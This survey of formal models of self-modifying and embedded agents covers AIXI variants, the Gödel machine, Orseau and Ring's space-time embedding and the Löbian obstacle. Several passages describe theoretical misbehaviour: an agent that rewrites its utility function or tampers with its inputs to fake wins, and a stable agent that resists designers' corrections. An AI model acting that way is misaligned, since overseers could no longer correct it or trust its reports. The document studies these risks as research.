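A realistic agent makes only harmless changes to itself. If a successor would act worse than the present policy after some possible percept, choosing it gives the agent lower expected utility than taking the same world action and keeping its policy, so an optimal agent doesn't choose it. The next policy must therefore be optimal too, and the same argument applies to each later choice of successor. Hibbard needed the rule about strict improvements to show that the agent doesn't modify itself. Everitt and colleagues let the agent break ties in any way and still show that each successor acts as well as the original would have, judged by the original utility function. Their result covers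 only histories that the agent can reach.

This stability has drawbacks. If the designers made a mistake in the utility function, the agent will resist their attempts to correct it. A realistic agent that can rewrite itself may also switch off its own exploration, because random exploration and Thompson sampling usually lower the reward it expects. It might need that exploration to discover what its actions do.

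### The chess program

Everitt and colleagues illustrate hedonistic self-modification with a program that plays chess through a text interface. The program submits strings such as "Knight F3" and receives a description of the game and a reward, which depends on whether the move was legal and whether either side has just won. Because of a bug, the interface also accepts a command that replaces the program's utility function with one that always returns 1. A hedonistic agent that finds the bug sends the command, because its new utility function returns 1 whether or not it wins.

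Whether this command is a new action depends on the alphabet. If $\mathcal{A}$ contains all strings up to some length, the command is already in it, and the bug gives it an effect the agent doesn't know about, self-modification. If $\mathcal{A}$ contains only legal chess moves, the agent cannot send the command, whatever bugs the interface has. In the formal model, each action pairs a move with a new utility function, and the agent knows from the start what the second part does, so the model doesn't cover the discovery described in the example.

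AIXI would have trouble making this discovery, even with the command in its alphabet. It learns from percepts, and under modification-independence the percepts after the command do not show that the utility function has changed. AIXI might read about the command in a manual, but its hypotheses would not connect the manual's utility function with the sum of rewards in its own formula.

A realistic agent would not send the command even if it understood it, because its present utility function rewards winning and a successor satisfied with every position would win fewer games. But the agent might still tamper with the chess software so that it reports false wins. The theorem does not cover this case, because the utility function stays the same and only the percepts change. Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, study this kind of tampering with a "delusion box", a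 device that lets an agent alter its own percepts. Suppose a reinforcement learning agent earns $\bar r$ per step without the box and 1 with it. They argue that it will use the box, at the latest, once it gives the box's existence a probability above $1/(2-\bar r)$, which is 2/3 for $\bar r=0.5$.

### Agents that make small mistakes

The theorem about realistic agents assumes that they always find the best action. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, study agents that only come within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible value, which they call $\varepsilon$-optimisers. If such an agent meets this standard at the start and can choose its successors, its expected loss at step $t$, compared with going back to its original policy, is at most

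$$\min\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{\gamma^{t-1}},\;\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right)$$

A loss of $\delta$ that begins at step $t$ counts as only $\gamma^{t-1}\delta$ at step 1, so an agent with a small error at the start can still have a large one later. With $\gamma=0.9$ and an error of up to $\varepsilon=0.1$ allowed at step 1, the loss can reach about 1 at step 23 and 10 from step 45 onwards. Since 10 is the most that any agent could earn from that point on, the agent may lose all of its remaining reward.

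Tětek and colleagues show that in some cases this happens to within a factor of $\gamma$. Suppose one action always has a utility of 1 and the other 0. The first 44 policies take the good action, and each appoints the next policy. Policies from the 45th onward take the bad action. With $\gamma=0.9$, the loss seen from step 1 is 0.9⁴⁴ × 10 ≈ 0.097, so the first policy is an $\varepsilon$-optimiser. Heavier discounting speeds up the decline, and with $\gamma=0.5$ the limit reaches its maximum by step 6.

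A single fixed policy could also take the good action for 44 steps and the bad one afterwards. So the contrast with agents that cannot modify themselves depends on assuming those agents stay within $\varepsilon$ of the best after every history, not only at the start.

Mistaken knowledge is less dangerous than imperfect optimisation. If a perfect optimiser's utility function is wrong by at most $\varepsilon$ at each step, the agent loses at most $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$, or 0.2 for $\varepsilon=0.01$ and $\gamma=0.9$. If its probabilities are wrong by at most $\varepsilon$, the limit is

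$$\frac{2}{1-\gamma}-\frac{2}{1-\gamma(1-\varepsilon)}$$

or about 1.65 with the same numbers. Neither limit grows with time, because the agent accepts only successors that are optimal by its own slightly wrong standards.

### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, describes an agent that has write access to its own code but must prove that a rewrite is useful before making it. It works as follows:

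1. The initial program contains a problem solver, which deals with the environment, and a proof searcher.
2. The searcher starts from axioms about the hardware, the initial program, the possible environments, the rewards and the utility function.
3. It produces candidate programs for rewriting the code, together with proofs about them.
4. If it proves that running a candidate now has a higher expected utility than keeping the present code, the machine runs the candidate. This may replace any part of the code, including the searcher.

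Keeping the present code means continuing to search, so a candidate rewrite has to be better than waiting for any rewrite the searcher might find later. Schmidhuber therefore calls a rewrite that meets this condition globally optimal, given the axioms and the utility function.

The Gödel machine is realistic in the sense used above, since it considers how a rewrite will change its later behaviour and judges the result by its present utility function. It can also account for the resources computation uses, which the 2016 model omits. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, the initial problem solver is AIXItl and pressing a lever always gives a reward. With a few simple axioms about the lever, the machine can quickly prove that it should interrupt AIXItl's long initial search, which gives none, and start pressing the lever.

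A Gödel machine could in principle also learn to stay cool in the HeatingUp game. If its axioms included the facts that computation heats the processor and that heat lowers the reward, it could prove that it should compute less. Its designers would not have to think of the shorter program, but they would have to supply axioms that allow for a link between computation and reward, because the machine cannot prove anything about an effect that its axioms leave out.

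Gödel showed that any consistent formal system that includes arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. The machine therefore has to ignore some useful rewrites, even with unlimited computing power. Schmidhuber is not worried by this, because humans can't do much without a proof either. That seems too quick, since engineers regularly install upgrades based on tests. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, warn that the rules for reasoning about successors can be so powerful that they become inconsistent and the agent may approve obviously bad changes, or so weak that it cannot approve even obviously good ones.

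### Using an option and discovering it

Replacing world actions with pairs enlarges the alphabet from outside, much as the engineer did by connecting the green lever. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that they assume their agent already knows what its self-modifications do, and they call relaxing this assumption an important next step. Tětek and colleagues also give their agents special actions for self-modification. They add that self-modification may be impossible to define for an embedded agent, because no clear boundary separates the agent from its environment.

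Listing self-rewriting as an action does not always make it useful either. Under modification-independence, Omega in the Precommitment game could not respond to the program it sees, so the agent would gain nothing by rewriting that program. In Orseau and Ring's 2011 model, the environment reads the agent's code, which allows for a partner that responds to it. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function*, argue that an advanced AI whose utility function others can partly observe might want to change it, for example to bargain or make promises more effectively.

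An agent might learn by trial which of its actions rewrite it. Ring and Orseau assume that their agent, which does not know in advance that its actions have separate parts, has explored enough to find out about the delusion box. The agent is doing ordinary learning about symbols already in its alphabet, and it can reprogram the box at the next step if it dislikes the result. Trying out a new policy is riskier. At the lever machine, an agent that picks R to see what happens will then follow R and never choose B again.

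## What becomes of actions when the environment computes the agent?

Even an agent that can choose its next program depends on machinery outside the environment to run it. Once chosen, the program takes over, and nothing in the environment can change it. Orseau and Ring removed this protection in their 2012 framework, space-time embedded intelligence. They start from a self-modifying agent with limited resources, then let the environment edit the agent's code, and finally let the environment run the code as well. The resulting framework has no set of actions, and the only choice left is the initial program.

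### A self-modifying agent with limited resources

The framework builds on two older ideas. Shane Legg's measure of intelligence scores agents by their expected reward over all computable environments, but it doesn't count the time the agents spend computing. AIXI scores highest, even though a real AIXI would compute forever without taking its first action. Under Stuart Russell's "bounded optimality", the best agent is the best program that a given machine can run. The machine runs the program for a fixed time per step, say 0.01 seconds, and takes a default action if the program has not produced one by then.

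Orseau and Ring allow the agent $\tilde t$ units of computation per step and $\tilde l$ bits for its code and working memory. At step $t$ the program $\pi_t$ reads the latest observation and outputs a world action $a_t$ together with the next program $\pi_{t+1}$. If $h$ is the history before step $t$, the value of running $\pi_t$ is

$$V(\pi_t,h)=\sum_{\langle a_t,\pi_{t+1}\rangle}\pi_t(\langle a_t,\pi_{t+1}\rangle\mid o_{t-1})\sum_{o_t}\rho(o_t\mid h\,a_t)\Big[\gamma_t\,u(h\,a_t o_t)+V(\pi_{t+1},h\,a_t o_t)\Big]$$

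The first factor is the probability that the program outputs this pair, and $\rho$ gives the probability of each observation. The utility $u$ scores the history so far between 0 and 1, and $\gamma_t$ is the weight of step $t$, with all the weights adding up to 1. The best agent is the program within the limits that has the highest value before anything has happened:

$$\pi^*=\arg\max_{\pi_1\in\Pi^{\tilde t,\tilde l}}V(\pi_1,\text{empty history})$$

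AIXI's formula maximizes over actions at every step, whereas this one maximizes only once, over first programs. It still includes actions, but only averages over those the program outputs.

### Space embedding: the environment edits the code

In the next version, the agent's code and memory are part of the environment. The program proposes a successor $\pi'_{t+1}$, and the environment returns the actual successor $\pi_{t+1}$. This may be an exact copy of the proposal, a damaged one, or an upgrade that an engineer installed overnight. The agent's output is now $a_t=\langle a'_t,\pi'_{t+1}\rangle$, and the environment's output is $o_t=\langle o'_t,\pi_{t+1}\rangle$. Orseau and Ring drop the limits on time and memory for the moment and write

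$$V(\pi_t,h)=\sum_{a_t}\pi_t(a_t\mid o'_{t-1})\sum_{o_t}\rho(o_t\mid h\,a_t)\Big[\gamma_t\,u(h\,a_t o_t)+V(\pi_{t+1},h\,a_t o_t)\Big]$$

This looks almost the same as before, but the program $\pi_{t+1}$ in the last term now comes from the environment instead of the agent.

The world action $a'_t$ and the proposed successor $\pi'_{t+1}$ never appear separately in this equation, so neither needs its own channel. The environment can read anything the agent leaves in its memory, and it can write observations into the same memory. Orseau and Ring therefore treat actions, observations and programs as the same kind of object, namely memory contents. Let $\pi_t$ be the contents at the start of step $t$, $\pi'_t$ the contents after the agent has computed, and $h$ the record of all earlier contents. The value is then

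$$V(\pi_t,h)=\sum_{\pi'_t}\pi_t(\pi'_t)\sum_{\pi_{t+1}}\rho(\pi_{t+1}\mid h\,\pi_t\pi'_t)\Big[\gamma_t\,u(h\,\pi_t\pi'_t\pi_{t+1})+V(\pi_{t+1},h\,\pi_t\pi'_t)\Big]$$

When the environment computes the agent, there is no longer a separate symbol $a$ for actions. A motor command is a group of bits that happens to be connected to a motor. In the Precommitment game, the registers that Omega inspects would have the same status as the output register, because both are memory that something in the world responds to.

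An environment that can read code can also penalize particular programs. Orseau and Ring point out that for every agent, some environment always gives that agent a reward of 0 and every other agent a reward of 1. So no agent that learns from rewards can match every other agent in all environments, even in the long run.

A further problem arises when the environment can alter the agent's memory of the past. Hibbard (2014), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, describes Orseau and Ring's result, from a companion paper, that in one such environment every deterministic agent always gets a reward of 0, while an agent that picks its actions at random gets $1/|\mathcal{A}|$ on average, or 0.25 with four actions. AIXI never needs to randomise, because the environment cannot alter its memory.

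### Space-time embedding: the environment runs the code

A device outside the world still turns $\pi_t$ into $\pi'_t$ in the space-embedded model. It does so instantly, however long the computation, and can even run uncomputable code. Orseau and Ring's last step is to give this job to the environment too. The world then produces both the change from $\pi_t$ to $\pi'_t$ and the change from $\pi'_t$ to $\pi_{t+1}$. They merge the two changes into one and relabel the memory contents, which gives

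$$V(\pi_{<t})=\sum_{\pi_t\in\Pi}\rho(\pi_t\mid\pi_{<t})\Big[\gamma_t\,u(\pi_{1:t})+V(\pi_{1:t})\Big],\qquad \pi^*=\arg\max_{\pi_1\in\Pi^{\tilde l}}V(\pi_1)$$

Here $\pi_{<t}$ is the sequence of memory contents before step $t$, and $\Pi^{\tilde l}$ is the set of first programs of at most $\tilde l$ bits. The time limit $\tilde t$ is no longer needed, because the world determines how fast its computers run. The length limit stays because the best first program might otherwise be infinitely long. It corresponds to the number of bits programmers are ready to write, and it applies only at the start, so the program can grow later if the world has room for it.

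Orseau described the idea more simply in an interview with Muehlhauser, *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*. He considered a block of memory on some computer or robot in a realistic world and asked which initial setting of its bits would lead to the best expected future.

For example, suppose the designers of a warehouse robot can fill only two bits of its memory, and know how the world will respond to each of the four possible programs. With a discount factor of 0.9, the programs might have these values:

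| First program | What happens in the world | Expected total utility |
|---|---|---|
| 00 | The robot idles and earns 0.2 per step | 2 |
| 01 | It moves boxes and earns 0.5 per step | 5 |
| 10 | It plans its moves carefully and earns 0.8 per step, but after each step there is a 1/2 chance that the heat turns its program into 00 | 3.1 |
| 11 | Its processor runs warm, which sets off a thermostat and opens a storeroom; it earns 0 in the first step and 1 in every later one | 9 |

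The third value solves $V=0.8+0.9\,(\tfrac12V+\tfrac12\cdot2)$. The designers choose program 11, although no list of actions includes heating the thermostat. They find this option because $\rho$ describes the whole machine's effect on the world, not only the effect of its output. The program itself does not need to make any comparisons.

### Can AIXI or the Gödel machine predict changes to itself?

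A space-embedded agent can in principle predict that people will update its code, for instance to give it new sensors. Orseau and Ring claim that AIXI, AIXItl and the Gödel machine cannot make such predictions even in principle. They add that, as currently defined, none of the three can predict or control how its actions affect the device that runs it.

Orseau and Ring grant one exception. The designers of a Gödel machine could set up a protocol through which outsiders submit new code, along with a proof that it would increase the machine's expected utility. The machine could check the proof and adopt the code. They call this a restricted form of external modification, because the code still changes only if the machine accepts the change. Hibbard points out that Schmidhuber models the Gödel machine as a program on a computer, but leaves out the chance that the environment will damage either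 of them, or that the computer will gain resources.

The claim about AIXI is correct only in a narrow sense. Orseau told Muehlhauser that a dualistic agent can predict that an anvil will destroy its sensors and motors, since these are part of its environment, and that it will receive no reward afterwards. AIXI's hypotheses also include worlds in which another program takes over its output, but they do not include a change in how AIXI itself chooses. Orseau considers the dualistic picture quite safe for an agent whose brain cannot break or age and does not react to drugs, heat or magnetic fields.

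### The heart and the gliders

Orseau and Ring illustrate the framework with the Game of Life, a grid of cells, each either live or dead. Each cell's next state depends only on its present state and those of its eight neighbours. Some patterns, called gliders, travel across the grid.

The agent starts as a square of cells, and the programmers choose which are live. Part of the pattern is the agent's "heart", which gliders from outside can destroy. The utility is 1 while the heart survives and 0 afterwards, so the best initial program is the one that keeps the heart intact for the longest expected time.

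Suppose the square is 100 cells wide, with the heart in the middle. There are $2^{10{,}000}$, or about $2\times10^{3010}$, possible starting patterns. A glider moves one cell diagonally every four steps, so it takes about 200 steps to get from the edge to the heart. If gliders hit an undefended heart with probability 1 in 1,000 per step, the heart survives 1,000 steps on average. A pattern that blocks nine out of ten gliders extends this to about 10,000 steps. Another pattern might detect gliders early and move the heart out of their way.

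The agent has no action "block" or "move", and the rules of the Game of Life determine everything after the start, so the probabilities in $\rho$ come entirely from not knowing the cells outside the square. An option in this world is an effect that at least one starting pattern would produce. Moving the heart is an option if some pattern of 100 by 100 cells would do it, but building a wall that needs a starting pattern of 200 by 200 cells is not.

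The agent also has no lasting boundary. The heart may drift out of the original square, and cells that began as surroundings may become part of the defence. Orseau and Ring suggest treating the later $\pi_t$ as a window onto whichever part of the world the utility function evaluates, even the whole grid. The pattern need not contain the utility function, and it can score well by protecting the heart even if no part of it represents hearts or gliders.

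*Agency in Conway's Game of Life* (Flint, 2021) poses a more ambitious version of the problem. The board has $10^{30}$ rows and columns, and someone controls the initial state of a corner with $10^{20}$ rows and columns, which is one cell in $10^{20}$. Can they fill the corner so that, for most initial states of the rest, the whole board later turns into a chosen picture, such as a smiley face? One way would be to build an AI in the corner.

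### Who chooses?

Any option that affects the utility counts in this framework, whether it works through heat, readable code, damage, upgrades or any other channel. But the agent no longer has a set of alternatives to choose from. AIXI can compare its actions after every history, whereas the function $V$ above can be used only to compare initial programs, and only by the people who write them. Orseau and Ring accept this consequence, writing that only the processes that define the initial program, such as its programmers, exercise genuine choice. They add that the programmers are also part of the environment.

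The embedded agents that Demski and Garrabrant describe lack a function from choices to outcomes. Space-time embedding restores this function, but only for someone who chooses at the beginning and can compare complete futures. The definition gives no way for a program that is already running to compare two things it could do next.

*what makes a theory of intelligence useful* separates three easily confused questions: which action is best, which policy is best when the environment may read it, and how best to build an agent physically. AIXI's formula answers the first, and Orseau and Ring's last equation answers the third. An answer to the third need not contain an answer to the first, because the best first program for a given machine may well include a planner with its own fixed list of actions. If that list is {red, blue}, the planner still has no value for the green lever.

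The designers also choose from a fixed list, which contains every program of up to $\tilde l$ bits for one particular machine. They might do better by moving the machine next to a window or by using a different computer, but neither option is in $\Pi^{\tilde l}$. Enlarging the framework to include these choices would require somebody to list them.

Some critics told Orseau that the framework is too general and loses what is essential to agency, which is dealing with inputs and outputs. He answered that it also covers stones, which ignore their inputs and always output the same thing, and that the real world is like this. An AI that copies itself onto many computers and robots may have no single set of inputs and outputs. Orseau also said that people who complain that the framework is too hard to use should blame the real world. He and Ring concede that hiding the interaction loop might be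 a step backwards from Russell's definition for AI systems with narrow tasks.

### An unspecified world

The equations give no values without $\rho$, the probability of each next memory state given the earlier ones. Orseau and Ring admit that "we greatly lack insight into $\rho$", that is, into the universe we live in. Hibbard calls the framework elegant and praises its generality, but he thinks it cannot be the basis of a solution because it includes no method for computing $\rho$. AIXI, by contrast, has a prior and Bayes' rule, which define how it learns about its environment. Wyeth and Hutter write that the framework seems to capture every problem of embeddedness, but they doubt it is a useful theory of intelligence because it assumes so little.

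The two-bit robot's designers could pick the best program only because the table listed what each one would do. If they had thought the thermostat was broken, they would have picked 01. The framework allows any beliefs about the world, including ones in which heat never has any effect, so it does not guarantee that anyone will notice an unlisted option.

Leuenberger (2017), in *Applications of Algorithmic Probability to the Philosophy of Mind*, uses Solomonoff's prior to calculate an agent's expected total utility given only its present state. A universal computer runs a random program and prints a sequence of "mind-states", each of which encodes the state of a brain. The agent knows its present mind-state but not its position in the sequence, so Leuenberger also puts a prior on the position and applies Bayes' rule.

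Almost all random programs print strings that have nothing to do with minds. Leuenberger replies that an agent can ignore any string whose utility its actions do not influence. But the formulas contain only mind-states, not actions, and the program has already determined the whole sequence. Leuenberger expects readers to deal with this as they do with the paradox of free will in ordinary life. The proposal therefore gives $\rho$ a definite value without showing how the agent could use it to make decisions. The formulas also require approximation, which Leuenberger says would need a new line of research.

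Hibbard's own alternative, the self-modeling agent, keeps actions and lets the set of them grow. He starts from the problem that an agent with a slow processor cannot work out what it would do with a faster one, because the calculation would itself need the faster processor. His agent learns from its record instead:

1. For each past action, it adds up the discounted utility that actually followed, and scales the sum to make up for the missing future.
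2. It looks for a program that is simple and predicts these values well from the actions.
3. It uses this program to predict the value of each possible next action, and chooses the highest.

For example, if utilities of 1, 1 and 1 followed an action and the discount factor is 0.9, the result is $(1+0.9+0.81)/(1-0.9^3)=10$, the value of an endless series of 1s. An agent whose utility rose after earlier upgrades could learn this way that upgrades are valuable, unlike the robot that always valued a faster processor at $V-1$.

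The action set at step $i$ is $\mathcal{A}_i$, and a map from $\mathcal{A}_{i-1}$ to $\mathcal{A}_i$ sends each old action to its counterpart in the new set. However, the map does not create new symbols. A newly connected green lever would have no past values, so its predicted value would depend entirely on how the learned program generalises.

### Agents that reason about their successors

Unlike AIXI, an agent in Orseau and Ring's framework sees its later selves as ordinary parts of the world, and it also has to convince itself that they will behave well. Fallenstein and Soares show that this is surprisingly hard for an agent that relies on formal proofs.

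Their model has a finite set of actions, and each action also fixes the agent's next internal state. It allows for a chance that the boundary between agent and environment breaks down, after which the agent no longer observes or acts in the usual sense.

The agent has a safe fallback policy, such as doing nothing, and an untrusted component that suggests improvements. It follows a suggestion only if this comes with a proof, in some formal theory $T$, that the suggested action has at least as much expected utility as the fallback. Now suppose the suggestion is to create a successor that works in the same way and checks proofs in a theory $T'$. The agent can read the successor's code and prove that it will either use its own fallback or act on a proof in $T'$. To conclude that the successor will do well, it also has to trust those proofs. Writing $\Box_{T'}\varphi$ for "$T'$ proves $\varphi$",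 it needs

$$T\vdash\;\Box_{T'}\varphi\rightarrow\varphi$$

If the successor uses the same theory, this fails. Let $\varphi$ be the statement $0=1$. The formula then means that $T$ never proves a contradiction, and by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a theory of this kind that proves its own consistency is inconsistent. Löb's theorem gives a sharper result, that $T$ proves $\varphi$ whenever it proves $\Box_T\varphi\rightarrow\varphi$. The agent could then prove any statement, including that its new fallback is the worst possible policy. If $T$ lacks the trust principle, the agent cannot justify even an obviously safe rewrite. Fallenstein and Soares call this the Löbian obstacle, a term from earlier work by Yudkowsky and Herreshoff.

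Too much trust leads to the "procrastination paradox". An agent wants someone to press a button at some point and does not care when. It reasons that if it waits, its next self will either press the button or have a proof that waiting is still fine, so the button will get pressed. It therefore waits, but it faces the same situation at every later step and never presses the button. This reasoning requires only that the agent trust its successor enough, and a version of it also affects a proposal that uses probabilities instead of proofs.

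There are two partial solutions. The agent can start with a strong theory and give each successor a weaker one, but then it can justify only a limited number of rewrites, for example seven if it starts at level seven. The second solution uses an endless sequence of sound theories, found by Fallenstein, in which each theory proves that the next is correct about a limited class of statements. These are statements that a checkable condition holds at every time $\ell$, for example that the AI has not destroyed the world by time $\ell$. An agent that uses this sequence can justify any number of rewrites, provided that its utilities and discount weights are computable.

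Gödel machines have the same problem and a further one. A Gödel machine cannot prove that its own theory is consistent. If the theory were inconsistent, the machine might later find a "proof" for any policy, including the best one. Fallenstein and Soares argue that because the machine cannot rule this out, it cannot prove that rewriting itself is strictly better than carrying on, and it needs that proof before any rewrite.

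Orseau and Ring had already considered self-reference in 2012. An embedded agent changes its environment by computing, so when it works out the consequences of its actions, it has to account for that calculation too. They answered that their definition avoids the issue because it assigns a value to every program, given the computation the world provides, and selects the one with the highest value. The selected program may or may not reason about itself, depending on which is better.

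This is a good reply for the definition, which requires no proofs, but it is less helpful to anyone who has to find the winning program. Fallenstein and Soares point out that the same definition describes the goal of a self-improving agent deciding what its next version should be. Such an agent has to choose from inside the world, with a limited processor, and needs some grounds for trusting a successor that may be smarter than it is.

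### A computation inside a universal world

*The World Is Bigger!* gives embedded agents inputs and outputs again. Its environments, such as the Game of Life, are "universal", meaning that they can run any algorithm, and "local", meaning that every cell follows the same rule and depends only on a finite neighbourhood. An agent consists of input cells $X$, output cells $Y$ and cells that hold its internal state $\Theta$. One function updates the internal state from the input, and another determines the output.

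The first main result gives a condition under which the ordinary interaction loop is accurate. Suppose one step of the agent takes $k$ steps of the world. If the cells that can influence $\Theta$ within those $k$ steps are exactly the input cells, then the agent is equivalent to a policy with memory interacting with a partially observable environment.

The actions here are the possible contents of the output cells, so 10 output cells in the Game of Life give $2^{10}=1{,}024$ actions. This action set depends on how one region of the grid works, and it lasts only as long as the region keeps working that way. The condition does not protect the agent from destruction either. A glider that will destroy the heart has to pass through the input cells first, so in the model the glider is an observation and the destruction of the heart is an update of the agent's internal state.

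The condition also restricts only what reaches the agent. In the Game of Life, the cells of $\Theta$ affect all their neighbours, including those not in $Y$. The agent can therefore affect its environment through side channels that its output function leaves out, as a processor does when it warms a room.

Every such agent also has a finite number of possible states. A region of 100 cells, for example, has $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$. If its input stays constant, the region must return to an earlier state within that many steps and then repeat itself. Some sequences of inputs and outputs are therefore impossible for the agent, whatever its program.

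The remaining theorems concern interactivity, which measures how much of an agent's complex behaviour is predictable from its past. It is the length of the shortest program that prints the agent's future inputs and outputs, minus the length of the shortest program that does so given the past ones. An agent that repeats "01" scores close to 0 because its behaviour is simple, and so does one that tosses coins, because its past doesn't help predict its future. An agent that repeats a random block of 1,000 bits scores about 1,000. If $C$ is the agent's capacity, the highest interactivity it can reach is between $\alpha C$ and $C$, up to constants, for some $\alpha$ below 1.

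Interactivity is uncomputable, so the paper replaces it with a measure that compares the prediction errors of a frozen copy of the agent's predictor with those of one that keeps learning. By this measure, an agent that stops learning is not optimal. This follows partly from the definition, because a predictor that has stopped learning makes the same errors as its frozen copy. In an experiment, deep linear networks maintained a high score while networks with the common ReLU nonlinearity collapsed. Each network saw only its own last action, a list of 1,000 numbers, so the experimenters had again fixed the form of its actions in advance.

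## Does it help if the agent predicts its own actions?

Space-time embedding removes the action set, so the running agent can no longer compare actions. A less drastic fix keeps the action set but has the agent predict its actions as well as its percepts. AIXI's hypotheses take its actions as inputs and don't explain where those actions come from. An agent with hypotheses about the origin of its actions might learn that radiation or an engineer can change them.

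### Joint AIXI

The most direct version applies Solomonoff's prior $M$ to the whole history instead of the percepts alone. Wyeth and Hutter call the resulting agent joint AIXI. Each of its hypotheses gives probabilities to the entire sequence $a_1e_1a_2e_2\ldots$, and the agent predicts the next percept by conditioning on the history $h$ and the action it has just taken:

$$M(e_t\mid h\,a_t)=\frac{M(h\,a_t\,e_t)}{M(h\,a_t)}$$

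Joint AIXI then plans as AIXI does, taking the best action at every future step, but with these probabilities in place of $\xi$.

When the agent predicts its own actions, taking an action changes the weights of its hypotheses. Suppose the agent has two hypotheses about a machine with a red and a blue lever, each with weight 1/2. Under the first, the agent pulls red 90% of the time and both levers always pay 1. Under the second, the agent pulls red 10% of the time and neither lever ever pays. Pulling red raises the weight of the first hypothesis to 0.9, so joint AIXI values red at 0.9 and blue at 0.1, even though the choice of lever doesn't affect the payout under either hypothesis. Decision theorists call this evidential reasoning. AIXI would ignore these predictions about its own actions and value both levers at 0.5.

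Researchers had usually assumed that this simple approach fails, but nobody had proved it. Wyeth and Hutter tested it on the simplest environment they could think of, in which the agent outputs 0 or 1 and receives the same number as its reward. In a history such as 00 11 11 00, every second bit is easy to predict.

AIXI learns this quickly because the echo environment has a positive weight in its mixture, which limits how often it can predict the reward badly, whatever actions it takes. Joint AIXI has no such guarantee. Wyeth and Hutter use an earlier theorem by Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane to show that, for some sequence of actions, the probability that joint AIXI's model gives to the whole series of correct echoes falls to 0. The model never stops making errors of at least a certain size. Solomonoff's guarantee doesn't apply because it requires the whole sequence to come from a hypothesis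 in the class, and these actions follow no computable rule.

The theorem assumes the actions could have been picked by an adversary, and nobody knows whether joint AIXI would produce such a sequence. In the echo environment, the best policy always outputs 1, and since that sequence is computable, the model would learn to predict it. The theorem shows that a proof of good behaviour would have to use some fact about how joint AIXI chooses its actions, but it does not show that the agent behaves badly.

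A small change to the predictor, called normalisation, gives a positive result. $M$'s probabilities for the next bit can sum to less than 1, and the rest is the chance that the sequence stops. Normalisation divides each bit's probability by their sum. For example, if $M$ assigns 0.6 to the correct echo, 0.001 to the wrong one and 0.399 to stopping, normalisation raises the probability of the correct echo to 0.998. Wyeth and Hutter show that the normalised model learns to predict every deterministic environment in AIXI's class, even if an adversary picks the actions, as long as the interaction never ends. The original model's lasting errors in the echo environment must therefore consist of probability assigned to stopping. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that the result extends to environments that involve chance, but they leave the question open.

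Joint AIXI's model can learn to predict that its actions will sometimes go wrong, but its planning doesn't use these predictions because its formula still maximises over every future action. As a result, the robot that cleans up after a nuclear accident would still go back into the contaminated room.

### The anvil problem

An older objection to AIXI, which Eliezer Yudkowsky named the anvil problem, is that a physically built AIXI might drop an anvil on its own head to see what happens. It might do this because none of its hypotheses makes its choices depend on a physical brain. Critics add that, as with the successor hypotheses, evidence of that dependence would come too late.

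Hutter does not expect AIXI to do this. He points out that people long believed in souls separate from their bodies and mostly got along fine. One reply is that pain protected them, and that people who cannot feel pain injure themselves badly. Designers could give AIXI a substitute for pain by lowering its reward whenever its hardware is at risk. AIXI would learn to avoid such situations long before it had a good model of what the signal meant. But the designers would have to foresee the dangers, and the agent would still have no hypothesis about how damage affects its choices.

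The disagreement depends partly on a gap in AIXI's definition. Maximising expected reward determines what AIXI does after any history it could have produced, but not after a history containing actions it would never have chosen. Such histories arise through action corruption. Let $f(a'\mid h,a)$ be the probability that, after history $h$, the hardware carries out $a'$ instead of the action $a$ that the agent's rule selects.

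The usual way to fill the gap is to let AIXI update on the actions in its record and plan from there. AIXI then behaves like someone who takes over a video game after watching a friend play it badly. The new player can learn about the game from the friend's mistakes, but has no reason to expect to make mistakes of their own.

### Hardened AIXI

Wyeth and Hutter devised a variant that fills the gap differently, which Wyeth calls hardened AIXI, after the radiation hardening of electronics. At every step, it recomputes from its percepts which actions it would have chosen so far, and puts these in place of the recorded ones. Suppose the cleaning robot has been in the contaminated room four times:

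| Visit | Action selected | Action carried out | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | clean | clean | 1 |
| 2 | clean | spill | 0 |
| 3 | clean | clean | 1 |
| 4 | clean | spill | 0 |

Ordinary AIXI's history contains the actions carried out, and cleaning has always produced a reward of 1 in that history. Hardened AIXI's history instead contains the actions selected, so it shows a reward of 1 only half the times the agent chose to clean. As visits accumulate, its estimated reward for the room approaches 0.5. It then stays in the corridor, where the reward is 0.6.

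A theorem makes this precise. Let $\mu$ be the true environment, and let $\mu_f$ be the environment in which the corruption is part of the rules, so that it receives the selected action, alters it according to $f$ and passes the result on to $\mu$. Then

$$V_{\mu}^{\,f\circ\text{hardened AIXI}}=V_{\mu_f}^{\,\text{AIXI}}$$

The left side is the expected reward of hardened AIXI in $\mu$ when $f$ corrupts its actions, and the right side is that of an uncorrupted AIXI in $\mu_f$. The two are equal because both agents select the same action after the same percepts, so the same action enters $f$ in each case. The proof requires AIXI to break ties between equally good actions consistently.

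If $\mu$ and $f$ are computable, $\mu_f$ is an ordinary environment in AIXI's class. Hardened AIXI therefore handles corruption as well as AIXI handles any other feature of its environment, and it has the same weaknesses, such as a bad prior.

This suggests a way to prevent the accident with the anvil. Before giving the agent powerful motors, engineers could briefly and harmlessly interfere with its hardware while it watches its arm through a camera. The arm would sometimes move in ways the agent had not selected. Hypotheses that connect these failures to the physics of the hardware would gain weight, and they would predict that crushing the hardware causes permanent failure. The agent would then avoid the anvil, even though it has no hypothesis in which its choices are the output of a brain.

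The argument is informal, and it assumes an agent that computes AIXI's choices almost exactly. A cruder approximation would improve with more computing power, so its recomputed actions would differ from those it originally selected. It might then treat its own past mistakes as corruption and conclude that a faster processor reduces corruption. Unlike an ordinary AIXI approximation, it would then have a reason to install the upgrade, but nobody has proved that this would happen.

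### Self-AIXI

Hardened AIXI attributes its malfunctions to the environment. An agent can also predict them directly, if it has a model of its own behaviour and uses it when it plans. Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, in *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, define such an agent, called Self-AIXI. In addition to AIXI's mixture $\xi$ over environments, it has a mixture $\zeta$ over policies, whose weights it updates by Bayes' rule each time it sees its own action. It chooses

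$$\pi_S(h)=\arg\max_{a\in\mathcal{A}}Q_{\xi}^{\zeta}(h,a)$$

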